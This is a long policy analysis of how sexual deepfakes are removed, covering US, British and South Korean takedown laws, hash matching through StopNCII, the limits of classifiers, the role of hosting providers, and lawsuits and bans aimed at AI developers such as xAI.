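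The Act protects a platform from claims over an image it removed in good faith because its publication appeared unlawful, but gives no equivalent protection to a platform that leaves an image up by honest mistake. If a moderator thinks a request has a one-in-ten chance of being genuine, and that a wrongful refusal has a one-in-a-hundred chance of bringing the full FTC penalty, then leaving the image up has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.01 × $53,088, or about $53. Few posts earn a platform that much, so deleting on request is the cheapest policy.

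Supporters of the law argue that a platform with a sensible ground for refusing a request has a defence, because a violation requires a failure to "reasonably comply". They add that a request about a clothed person is not valid, which a moderator can see quickly. They also argue that removing a lawful post does less harm than leaving up a sexual image, because a platform can restore the post a week later but nobody can make viewers forget the image. For this reason, P5, whose photo spread from Tumblr, wanted platforms to remove images first and review them afterwards.

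Supporters of removal on request can also argue that copyright safeguards are a poor fit for sexual deepfakes, because a counter-notice would let the person who posted a deepfake force the victim to go to court. Asking victims for stronger proof would create more files like those that ended up on a public website after victims wrote to Google.

These answers justify quick removal but not the lack of an appeal afterwards. Someone whose lawful post was removed could ask for a review while the image stays down, and this would not harm a genuine victim as long as the platform kept the victim's identity secret. Britain comes closer to this. Its Online Safety Act already requires platforms to deal with complaints from users whose posts they have removed as illegal, and the new law also gives the person who reported the image a faster way to complain. A British platform can refuse a request if it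 believes that the image does not qualify or that the requester is not the person shown. Ministers can also demand more evidence from requesters if people misuse the system.

No one has published a count of false requests under the American law, so any estimate of their number is a guess. The history of copyright takedown requests suggests that people will abuse the law, and platforms' incentives suggest that they will rarely refuse false requests.

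### Who the regulator chooses to pursue

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline, welcomed the new criminal offence in 2025 but opposed the removal rules. It shared the digital rights groups' worry about false requests, and added that the FTC might enforce the law selectively. It warned that platforms on good terms with the government could safely ignore victims, while others could face penalties for political reasons. Its objection carries particular weight because it exists to help victims and has no interest in protecting platforms.

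The charity had grounds for concern. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and in the same month he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was. Section 3 gives enforcement power to the FTC and does not let victims sue a platform that misses the deadline, so a victim has no other remedy under those rules if the agency decides not to act.

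The list of companies that received reminders offers little support so far for the charge of uneven enforcement, since it includes X, whose owner, Elon Musk, spent heavily to elect Trump. But a reminder carries no penalty, and only penalties against companies both friendly and unfriendly to Trump would show that enforcement is even. A right to sue would make victims less dependent on one agency, although few could afford a lawyer.

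### Private and encrypted messages

Congress excluded email from the removal rules but included messages, and the FTC lists messaging services among the platforms that must comply. The rules do not exempt end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipients read a message. Before the law passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that an encrypted service cannot inspect its users' messages to find an image. It feared that companies would weaken encryption to avoid penalties. Victims of stalking and domestic violence are among the people who depend on encryption.

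The Act's wording gives such services some protection. A request must contain enough information to locate the image, and a service need only make reasonable efforts to find known copies. A company that cannot see an image has a good argument that it has complied, but it would have to make that argument to the FTC or a judge, and a cautious company may not want to rely on it.

This objection matters less than it seems in the South Korean cases, because Telegram does not use end-to-end encryption for group chats. The company could read and delete posts in rooms like those on the school map. The obstacle is that the victim is not in the chat room, so she can't tell Telegram where to find an image she has never seen. A member who reports it for her needs her authorization for the request to be valid.

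### Finding the image first

Basha also pointed out that many victims cannot find where to report an image. The American law should help with that, since it requires every platform it covers to display a clear notice in plain language. Victims still have to find the image themselves, and neither the American nor the British deadline helps with that.

The 48 hours begin when the request arrives. Until then, a platform can host a sexual deepfake for years without missing the deadline.

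## The view that platforms should search for the images themselves

Other campaigners and regulators want a platform's responsibility to begin when someone uploads an image, whether or not a victim has complained. They want platforms to check each new image and those already on their servers.

### The case for searching

Only the platform can look at every picture its users post. Outsiders mostly have to search by name, as Shultz did, while the platform can compare the pictures themselves as users upload them.

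Searches by platforms could also help people who don't know they are victims. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope describe how their former partners raped them while they were unconscious and took images without their knowledge. Watts said many women who suspect the same happened to them now search the internet for pictures of themselves. "I believe the responsibility needs to be on the sites and the moderators," she said. The images of Watts and Stanhope were real, but many deepfake victims also don't know that images of them exist.

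Removing images on request is also becoming more work. Staff at Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline reported about a third more images in 2025 than in 2024, according to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). Refuge argues that automatic matching can stop an image before it circulates.

Stanhope doubted that sites would search for the images voluntarily, because so many people are looking for the material. That fear is reasonable for any site that earns money from visitors, and it is why supporters of searching want the law to require it.

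### South Korea's filters

After the Nth Room case, South Korea's National Assembly changed the telecommunications law in May 2020 to make larger platforms prevent the spread of illegal sexual material. Since December 2021 they have had to compare videos posted in public areas with a database of footage that the standards commission has already judged illegal. Private chats are exempt. When the filter started, users of KakaoTalk's open chat rooms complained of censorship because the app was checking harmless videos, including one of a cat.

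The companies must also report each year on what they did. *'성 착취물' 등 불법영상 14만여 건 삭제·차단* (장, 2026) summarises the 2025 reports from 83 companies, including Naver, Kakao, Google and Meta. The reporting duty applies to file-sharing services, and to social networks, chat services, search portals and similar businesses with at least 1 billion won in sales or 100,000 average daily users.

Users and organisations acting for victims reported 185,662 items to these companies in 2025, and the companies removed or blocked 140,996 of them (76%). These removals show little about searching, because somebody had to report each item first. The companies' technical measures are better evidence, since they stopped more than 1 million uploads in the same year. That total includes secretly filmed footage and child abuse material as well as deepfakes, and it may count repeated attempts to post the same file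 separately.

Reports fell 17.7% from 2024 and removals fell 22.2%, which the media regulator attributes to better prevention. Better prevention should also have reduced the national centre's deletion cases, but those rose by about 6% in the same year. Some of the material may have moved to services that the duty doesn't cover, or people may have reported less of it. Because removals fell more than reports, companies removed a smaller share of what people reported, down from about 80% to 76%.

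### Britain's hash-matching measures

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse. Ofcom's codes of practice set out steps that satisfy the Act. Ofcom announced in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), published on 18 May, that it would add hash matching for intimate images to the codes, and the measure took effect on 30 September. A company may use another method if it can prove that it works equally well. The minister presenting the change to Parliament called it a clear legal expectation, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that publishes parliamentary records.

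Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the measure applies to services where users can post pictures or videos and the risk of intimate image abuse is high, if the service mainly hosts pornography, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. The largest services have to comply even if their risk is only medium. A similar measure applies to search engines.

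A platform must check existing public images within a reasonable time, and new ones before British users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. When it learns of an abusive image that is missing from its hash database, it must take reasonable steps to add it. A single successful removal request can therefore lead the platform to block later uploads of the same picture. The American law encourages this blocking but does not require it.

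By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name. Several services were installing StopNCII's matching system. Others had blocked visitors from Britain, which leaves the images online for people in other countries, as South Korea's access blocks do.

Jess Smith, who works on online safety at Ofcom, told STV News that under the measure a victim would "need to report it once" and would not have to trawl the internet. Watts replied that the measure would not help women who have no picture to report. A platform can only match images against hashes that someone has supplied, and for adults the main supplier is StopNCII.

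### How StopNCII works

SWGfL developed StopNCII with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *How StopNCII.org Works* and the service's *FAQ* describe the process:

1. The victim opens the website and selects up to 20 images or videos stored on their own device.
2. The website's software calculates a hash of each file on that device. The file never leaves the device, and the victim can delete it afterwards.
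3. The device sends the hashes to StopNCII's database, and the victim receives a case number and a PIN.
4. StopNCII passes the hashes to the participating services, which compare them with the images that users upload.
5. When an upload matches, the service reviews it and removes it if it breaks the service's rules.
6. The services keep looking for matches, and the victim can check the case or withdraw it at any time.

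StopNCII collects no names. It keeps an email address for three days if the victim chooses to give one, and IP addresses for up to 30 days. Victims had to give far more information in their removal requests to Google. But because StopNCII collects so little, a victim who loses the PIN can never get back into the case.

Only the person shown can submit an image to StopNCII, so a friend or volunteer cannot do it for them, as an authorised friend can under the American removal law. The person must have been over 18 in the picture; images of children go to Take It Down instead. StopNCII accepts deepfakes, and a victim who can see one online but has no file can hash a screenshot after removing any border around the picture. A victim who has no file and cannot get into the chat room where the picture is circulating has nothing to hash.

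SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) lists the participating services at the end of 2025:

- social networks and messaging: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X and Bluesky
- adult and subscription services: Aylo (the owner of Pornhub), OnlyFans, RedGIFs, F2F, PlayHouse and Patreon
- others: Microsoft's search engine Bing, the link-shortening service Bitly and the classified advertising site Vivastreet

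Google was not yet on the list, although it had promised in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* in September 2025 to start using the hashes within months. Telegram and Discord were also missing. StopNCII covers only public areas of a service, so it doesn't reach encrypted messages.

By then people had opened more than 785,000 cases to protect 2 million images, almost twice as many images as a year earlier. These figures indicate demand but don't measure how many uploads the hashes stopped.

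Victims could save a lot of time if platforms searched for the images themselves. Under the American law, the hypothetical victim with 40 copies on ten platforms would spend about 65 hours in a year. If seven of the ten platforms used StopNCII and caught every re-upload, the victim would still spend 5 hours sending the first ten requests and half an hour creating the hashes, but would then have only three platforms to deal with, which would take 1.5 hours a month. The total would be 5 + 0.5 + (12 × 1.5) = 23.5 hours.

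Meta plans to use StopNCII to share with other companies the hashes of intimate images it has removed from its own apps. A deepfake victim would not then need a copy of the picture, because Meta has the file. If other companies did the same, a successful report to Instagram could also get the picture blocked on Reddit.

### What matching misses

That calculation assumes that matching catches every copy. StopNCII hashes photos with two widely used methods, PDQ and PhotoDNA. PDQ turns a picture into 256 binary digits, and its designers suggest treating two pictures as the same if they differ in 31 digits or fewer. Unrelated pictures usually differ in about 128. Cropping a photo or adding a filter may change too many digits for a match, and the *FAQ* tells victims to hash an edited copy separately.

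StopNCII uses MD5 hashes for video, which match only identical files, so trimming a second off a clip prevents a match. Ofcom's measure permits exact matching for video when a platform's database doesn't support anything better, so a British platform could follow the code and still let the trimmed clip through.

A platform can catch more altered photos by raising the number of digits that may differ, but it will then flag more unrelated ones. Engineers describe this trade-off using recall, the share of abusive images that the system flags, and precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive. Ofcom lets each company choose the balance but requires it to record its decision in writing and review it at least every six months.

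Hash matching cannot find a picture that nobody has hashed, whatever its settings. Cha and colleagues report that one automated account on Telegram took five to seven seconds to make each sexual deepfake. At that speed it could produce 500 to 700 new images an hour, none of which would match anything in a database. Hash matching therefore works well for images that thousands of people repost, such as the Taylor Swift deepfakes, but poorly for a school chat room where members request new ones.

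### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

Finding new images requires a different kind of software, called a classifier, which is trained on many labelled pictures to estimate whether a picture belongs to a category, such as nudity. It can recognise a naked body in a new picture, but it cannot determine whether the person agreed to the picture, because the image doesn't record consent. A convincing deepfake can look like a photo that an adult performer chose to publish.

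Platforms that ban nudity don't have to determine whether the people shown consented. 박 (2026), in *웃고 넘긴 AI 딥페이크, 누군가에겐 범죄…플랫폼 책임 어디까지*, found that Naver, Kakao, Meta, YouTube and TikTok had no separate monitoring or reporting category for deepfakes in South Korea, because their rules on obscene and violent posts already cover them. A nudity classifier is enough on such a platform, though it also removes lawful pictures. Sites that allow pornography have to establish consent. OnlyFans forbids intimate images unless everyone shown has expressly consented. If a site makes uploaders prove this before a picture appears, victims don't have to search for it there. Marks that developers place in AI output could show that a picture is synthetic, but not whether the person shown consented.

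Even a better classifier that could recognise abuse directly would struggle on a general platform, because abusive images are rare there. If 100 of 1,000,000 uploads were abusive, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 95 abusive images and 9,999 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. At 30 seconds per flag, a moderator would need 84 hours to review them all. Deleting every flagged image without review would remove about 105 lawful pictures for each abusive one.

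Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common the thing is to begin with. The same detector does far better on a site where one upload in ten is abusive:

| | General platform | High-risk site |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Abusive images | 100 | 100,000 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 95,000 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 91.3% |

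This supports Ofcom's decision to start with high-risk services. It also explains why regulators prefer hash matching on the largest platforms, since comparing images with specific pictures should produce far fewer false flags than judging what an image contains. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged only one lawful image in 100,000, it would make about ten mistakes, and nine in ten of its flags would be correct.

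### Searching by face

A deepfake keeps the victim's face, so software that recognises faces could find new fakes as well as old ones. The software converts measurements of the face in a reference photo into a string of numbers and looks for faces in other pictures with similar strings. A victim could submit one ordinary portrait and learn about images that no friend or volunteer had come across.

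Accuracy is less of an obstacle for a search for one victim's face than it is for a classifier. If a program compares the face with 10 million pictures and wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, it returns pictures of about 100 strangers. If the platform first uses a nudity classifier to limit the search to the 1% of pictures that show nudity, the program should return only about one. The victim could quickly dismiss that picture, but would have to look at it.

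The greater difficulty is privacy. Measurements of a face that can identify someone are biometric data, and under British and European law a company generally needs explicit consent, or another narrow legal ground, to process them. A victim can consent to the measurement of their own face, but the program also has to measure the faces of everyone else in the pictures. Without strict identity checks, stalkers could also use the search tool to find a former partner's pictures or expose a performer who works under another name.

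YouTube began offering a limited version of such a search to some video creators in October 2025. They supply an identity document and a selfie video, and YouTube looks for AI-altered videos that use their faces. Google, which owns YouTube, passed on the removal requests of South Korean victims, so victims there may hesitate to give it a scan of their faces.

### Unverified hashes and private messages

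Hash matching raises privacy questions too, though milder ones. StopNCII never receives the pictures, so it cannot check that a hash comes from an intimate image. A malicious person could submit the hash of a rival performer's work or of an embarrassing news photo. Ofcom's code calls hashes that haven't been checked this way unverified. The first time an upload matches one, the platform must treat the match only as grounds for suspicion and review the picture. After that, it may remove matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. A platform that finds a hash is wrong must try to have it removed from the database.

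Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human checking where a platform uses unverified hashes or has set its system to catch as much as possible. A platform can check less when review would delay removal and the system has proved reliable. It should also consider whether a wrong decision would cause the uploader to lose income or access to the service. Review also has a drawback for victims, because each check means a stranger looks at their body, or at a fake version of it.

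Every ordinary user's public pictures go through the same comparison. Ofcom limits the measure to publicly shared content, which the Act defines partly by how many people can see it and how access is restricted. A Telegram room with over 220,000 members could count as public, but a room of a dozen classmates probably would not. Extending the duty to encrypted messages would mean weakening the encryption or checking pictures on people's phones before they send them. Once such a system existed, a government could order companies to add other kinds of material to the list. The current limit protects people from that risk, but it leaves small private rooms to volunteers and the police.

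Large companies accept searching in principle. Microsoft told STV News that it already used hash matching, but wanted the British framework to be proportionate and flexible and to respect rights. Google said it had invested deeply in protections, including hash matching.

### The companies behind the sites

A site that exists to publish sexual deepfakes will not search for them to delete them, so some researchers want to place that duty on the companies that keep such sites running. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale published the study *The Backbone of Abuse* on 30 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), they checked 400 web addresses in February and March and found 88 sites hosting sexual deepfakes, including 38 dedicated to them. Most of the dedicated sites held thousands of files, mainly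 of celebrities.

The researchers then used web-analysis tools to identify each site's suppliers. Some sites had several suppliers of one kind, and the tools could not identify every supplier, so the totals differ from 38:

| Service to the 38 dedicated sites | Most common supplier found | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 |
| Directing web addresses to the site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 |
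| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 |
| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 |

Google also supplied security certificates, which browsers need for an encrypted connection, to 31 of the 38 sites. The domain seller Namecheap had registered 13 of the sites' addresses. The hosting figure may overstate Cloudflare's role, because Cloudflare often relays traffic for sites whose files are stored on another company's computers. Even so, a few companies' decisions could affect most of the sites.

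Morgan told the news site 404 Media that providers should "cut the distribution supply and stop enabling these sites." Google replied that it blocks advertising or suspends accounts that break its rules, but could not investigate without the sites' names. That is a fair request, and the researchers could share the names privately without advertising the sites. Cloudflare and Proton did not comment, although Proton's terms prohibit illegal use. WordPress.org, whose software the tools found on many of the sites, said that anyone can install the software and that the organization has no control over the result.

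Cloudflare reported 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, which shows that it can act. It reported no voluntary terminations of domains in that period. Child abuse material is easier to judge because consent is never in question, but the dedicated deepfake sites are not hard to judge either, since they exist to publish fakes made without consent.

Pressure has worked on other suppliers. After WIRED found in 2024 that nudify sites let visitors log in with accounts from large technology companies, Discord and Apple closed developer accounts connected to the sites. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* still found Google sign-in on 53 of 85 such sites, and Amazon or Cloudflare services on 62. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind these images, also includes payment processors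 among the companies whose services the trade depends on.

These companies can usually only cut off a whole site, which is a blunt remedy for the 50 sites in the study that also hosted other material. Cloudflare argued in 2022 that security providers, like telephone companies, shouldn't drop customers over their content. Days later it dropped a harassment forum, citing threats to people's lives. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, notes that the forum was still online in November 2025, on a day when a fault at Cloudflare took down X and ChatGPT for hours. MrDeepFakes, by contrast, closed for good after one provider withdrew. A determined owner can find another supplier, but some will decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

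## The view that AI developers should carry the cost

State agencies and platforms that search for sexual deepfakes are paying to undo harm that began with someone else's product. Some lawyers, legislators and campaigners want AI developers to pay instead. They argue that developers profit from tools that make the images and could prevent an image for less than a victim spends finding and removing its copies, yet leave the cost to people who never used the tools. If they are right, charging developers would be fairer than leaving victims or taxpayers to pay, and would give developers a reason to prevent the abuse.

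The argument fits some developers better than others. The developer of a nudify app earns its money from the abuse itself. A company with a general image generator earns most of its money from other uses, and someone who publishes an open-weight model for free may earn nothing.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou described factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' laundry. The factory doesn't pay for the extra washing, so its goods are too cheap and it makes too many of them. Pigou proposed a tax equal to the damage. In 1972 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle, under which polluters bear the cost of preventing and controlling pollution.

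A second source is Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding work in the economic study of liability. Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply, whether or not that person was morally to blame. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

Calabresi's test makes it harder to justify charging developers, because users can prevent sexual deepfakes at no cost by not making them. Supporters of charging developers can reply that liability only works on people whom the law can find and who have something to lose. South Korea already requires offenders to pay for deletion, but often nobody can identify them, and many of the suspects police catch are teenagers. Developers are easier to find and often have money.

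People who apply this reasoning to sexual deepfakes mostly use legal rather than economic terms. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued Elon Musk's company xAI in January 2026 over images that its chatbot, Grok, made of her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, called xAI "a public nuisance and a not reasonably safe product", according to Newsday. Courts have long used the doctrine of public nuisance against polluters, and product liability rests partly on the idea that a manufacturer can foresee a hazard better than the person injured.

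### When prevention is cheaper

Suppose that without a safeguard, users of an image generator would make sexual deepfakes of 10,000 people in a year, and each victim would spend 80 hours on removal, like the victim with 40 copies in the earlier example. At $15 an hour, the victims' time is worth 10,000 × 80 × $15 = $12 million. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and blocks half of these cases would save victims $6 million worth of time.

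Some blocked users will switch to another tool, which reduces the saving, but the safeguard still pays for itself unless more than five in six switch (5,000 × 1/6 × $1,200 = $1 million). If the generator's users would have targeted only 100 people, the safeguard would save at most $60,000, less than it costs. The case for charging a developer therefore depends on how much abuse its product enables and how easily abusers can switch to another tool. These sums leave out fear, depression and lost work, so they understate the value of prevention.

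### Four ways to make developers pay

| Form | What the developer bears | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudify apps | Loss of the business, plus penalties | Minnesota's law on hold; the European Union has agreed a ban |
| Duty to build in safeguards | Cost of prevention | Part of the European Union's ban |
| Liability to victims | Damages | Minnesota's right to sue on hold; suits under general law pending |
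| Levy to fund removal | A regular payment, whether or not anyone proves fault | Only an idea |

Only the levy would directly pay for removing images that already exist. The others reduce the number of new images or compensate a victim who wins in court.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification tools outright, although Texas and California had passed laws aimed at operators, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means showing an intimate body part that the original picture did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the person pictured. The law also bans advertising such a service.

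A victim can sue for up to three times the actual damage, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Each year's penalties go to organisations that serve victims of sexual assault, domestic violence, child abuse and other crimes, so some of the developer's money would reach support services. But they would receive it only after the state won a case, and the law does not set any of it aside for removing images.

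xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. The Justice Department's filing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, did not take a side on whether to suspend the law. It argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

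On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban, which lawmakers had passed by 197 votes to 1. He wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI's delay in suing suggested it faced no urgent harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). However, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

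xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while the case continues, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Minnesota therefore cannot enforce the most direct attempt yet to make developers pay, and neither court has explained whether the Constitution allows it.

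### Lawful uses and protected speech

The ban imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable without knowing about an image or intending anyone to make it. Jeff Kosseff, a lawyer who writes about online speech, told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that the law applies whether or not the person shown consented, and even if the company tried to stop the use. He called the goal noble but asked whether the penalties would have a chilling effect on the whole technology.

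If 100,000 people tried to misuse a general image tool and its filters stopped 99.9% of them, 100 would succeed, and the maximum penalties would come to $50 million. Judges can impose far less, but a developer can't be sure that they will, so it might refuse to edit any picture of a person.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem with bookshops in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The court reasoned that shops would then stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful ones too. Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what state of mind must be proved against AI companies.

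Minnesota's criminal code strengthens the objection because its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and buttocks. A clothing shop's program that shows a customer in a swimsuit could therefore break the law, even if she uploaded the photo herself. The definition may also cover the bikini images that many women complained about on X, which a narrower ban on fake nudes would not cover.

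Minnesota can answer that an image generator produces the picture itself, whereas a bookseller only passes on what an author wrote. The state's lawyers also argued that xAI was unlikely to succeed with its free-speech claim, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). The ACLU of Minnesota supports prohibiting access to the technology, even though the ACLU is a civil liberties group that often opposes restrictions on speech. However, its summary, *HF 1606* (2026), describes tools that make non-consensual images, while the law's text has no consent requirement.

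Exempting consenting adults and giving companies a defence when they had taken reasonable precautions would resolve most of the legitimate worries about the law. These changes would also shift less of the cost to developers, because victims would still bear the cost of any images that got past a reasonable filter. The law would still apply in full to nudify apps, which take no precautions because their purpose is to make these images.

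### Bans and safeguards in Europe

The European Union has moved towards a rule of that kind. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safety measures. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a ban in May, with companies due to comply from 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how regulators will use it.

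The ban forces nudify apps to close, but the exemption lets a general image generator stay on the market if its built-in safeguards prevent this use. UNICEF has also called on developers to build protections into their products from the start. The exemption's effect depends largely on which safeguards regulators accept as effective, and a company will usually know more than the regulator about how often its filters fail.

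British ministers promised in December 2025 to outlaw making and supplying nudify tools. They chose to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in April 2026 and also targets AI models made to produce child sexual abuse material. Criminal law can punish a developer who has no money to pay damages, but it does not compensate victims or volunteers, and it works only if the police can find the developer in a country that will cooperate.

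### Suing the developer

Victims in the United States have gone to court without waiting for a new law. On 2 January 2026, a South Carolina woman posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini (Hendrix, 2026). Under the name Jane Doe, she became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed on 23 January. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group.

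Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes a complaint alleging defective design, negligence and public nuisance. The plaintiffs say that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from demand for the images. They also say that xAI could have added safeguards and saved money by not doing so, which makes the complaint a legal version of the argument that developers should carry the cost.

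Two other proposed class actions make more specific claims about how developers built their models. In July, a suit over abuse images of children added as a defendant Stability AI, a British company that helped release the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs allege that the company trained an early version on data containing explicit material, released it without adequate safeguards and later weakened stronger safeguards after users complained (SC Media, *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs*, 2026). The new plaintiffs say people used the companies' tools to make sexual images of them as children (Huo, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, 2026). In August, another suit alleged that xAI reuses abusive images from Grok as training data (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor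 Says*).

The newest suit shows how much work a victim may do before reaching a court. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl, sued on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) says her complaint describes images that sexualised her and removed her hijab. She says she reported them to X and Grok, but X hid them only from her. She then went to the police, who advised her to make her account private. None of these allegations has been proven, but Harlan and colleagues also found that X hides a reported post only from the person who reported it.

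Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, may not protect American AI developers. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent investment advertisements, a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed in March 2026 on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make it a creator of the content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs eventually lost, according to Eric Goldman's blog (2026), which also describes a companion ruling that Section 230 does protect the algorithms that spread an advertisement. By the same logic, a company could be liable for generating a sexual deepfake but not for recommending one that a user had uploaded.

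Most rulings for or against xAI so far have been about procedure. In July a California judge let the women in the January class action keep using pseudonyms, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI also tried to halt the case and move it to Texas, while four plaintiffs fought to keep it in California, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The judge refused xAI's request on 28 September, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

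St. Clair has had less success. She says xAI failed to remove the images after she asked it to publicly and privately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). xAI countersued, claiming she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. In July a New York judge declined to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked a higher court to intervene, Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In August xAI asked a Texas court to keep its own suit against her going, Law360 reported in *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

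Litigation can replace one kind of unpaid work with another. A victim who sues needs a lawyer and saved evidence, and may face a countersuit and a year of argument about which court should hear the case. A class action spreads that burden over many people, so it better suits victims who can't afford to sue alone.

### Suing the person who made the image

xAI's position is that the wrongdoer is the user. It says that its rules forbid sexual images of real people without consent and that Grok has "rigorous protections" against them. In July it sued a user whom it accused of evading those protections, although Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) pointed out that victims were suing xAI over the same problem.

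The main American bill for victims also focuses on users. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate on 13 January 2026. It would let the person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) gives the details:

- damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or else the victim's actual losses and the defendant's profits
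- ten years to sue, counted from the victim's discovery of the image or 18th birthday, whichever is later
- court protection for the victim's identity and for the images

The bill is much narrower than Minnesota's law because the defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored the lack of consent. A victim might argue that a chatbot's operator "made" the image, and that letting the chatbot continue after thousands of complaints was reckless. But a developer that could show it had taken real precautions would probably not be liable.

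The DEFIANCE Act's narrow scope has won it support from groups that worry about censorship. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which warned that the Take It Down Act would cause wrongful removals, has endorsed the DEFIANCE Act. So has Fight for the Future, whose campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* praises the bill for targeting the abuse precisely.

The House had not voted on the bill by early December. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny a victory to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028. Paris Hilton, who has campaigned for the bill, returned to Congress on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends, supporters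 will have to start again in the next one.

People who use AI to make sexual deepfakes are morally to blame, and holding developers liable need not reduce the users' liability. But relying on users to pay for removal works badly. A victim with a $150,000 judgment would collect little from a teenager with no savings, and nothing from someone nobody can identify. The user's guilt also doesn't settle whether the developer should have made the offence so easy.

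### Labels on AI images

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to label what it produces, including a clear notice on realistic fakes. Fines can reach 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, but the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing them. The labelling duty does not apply to ordinary users, and it is unlikely to cover a person running an open-weight model at home.

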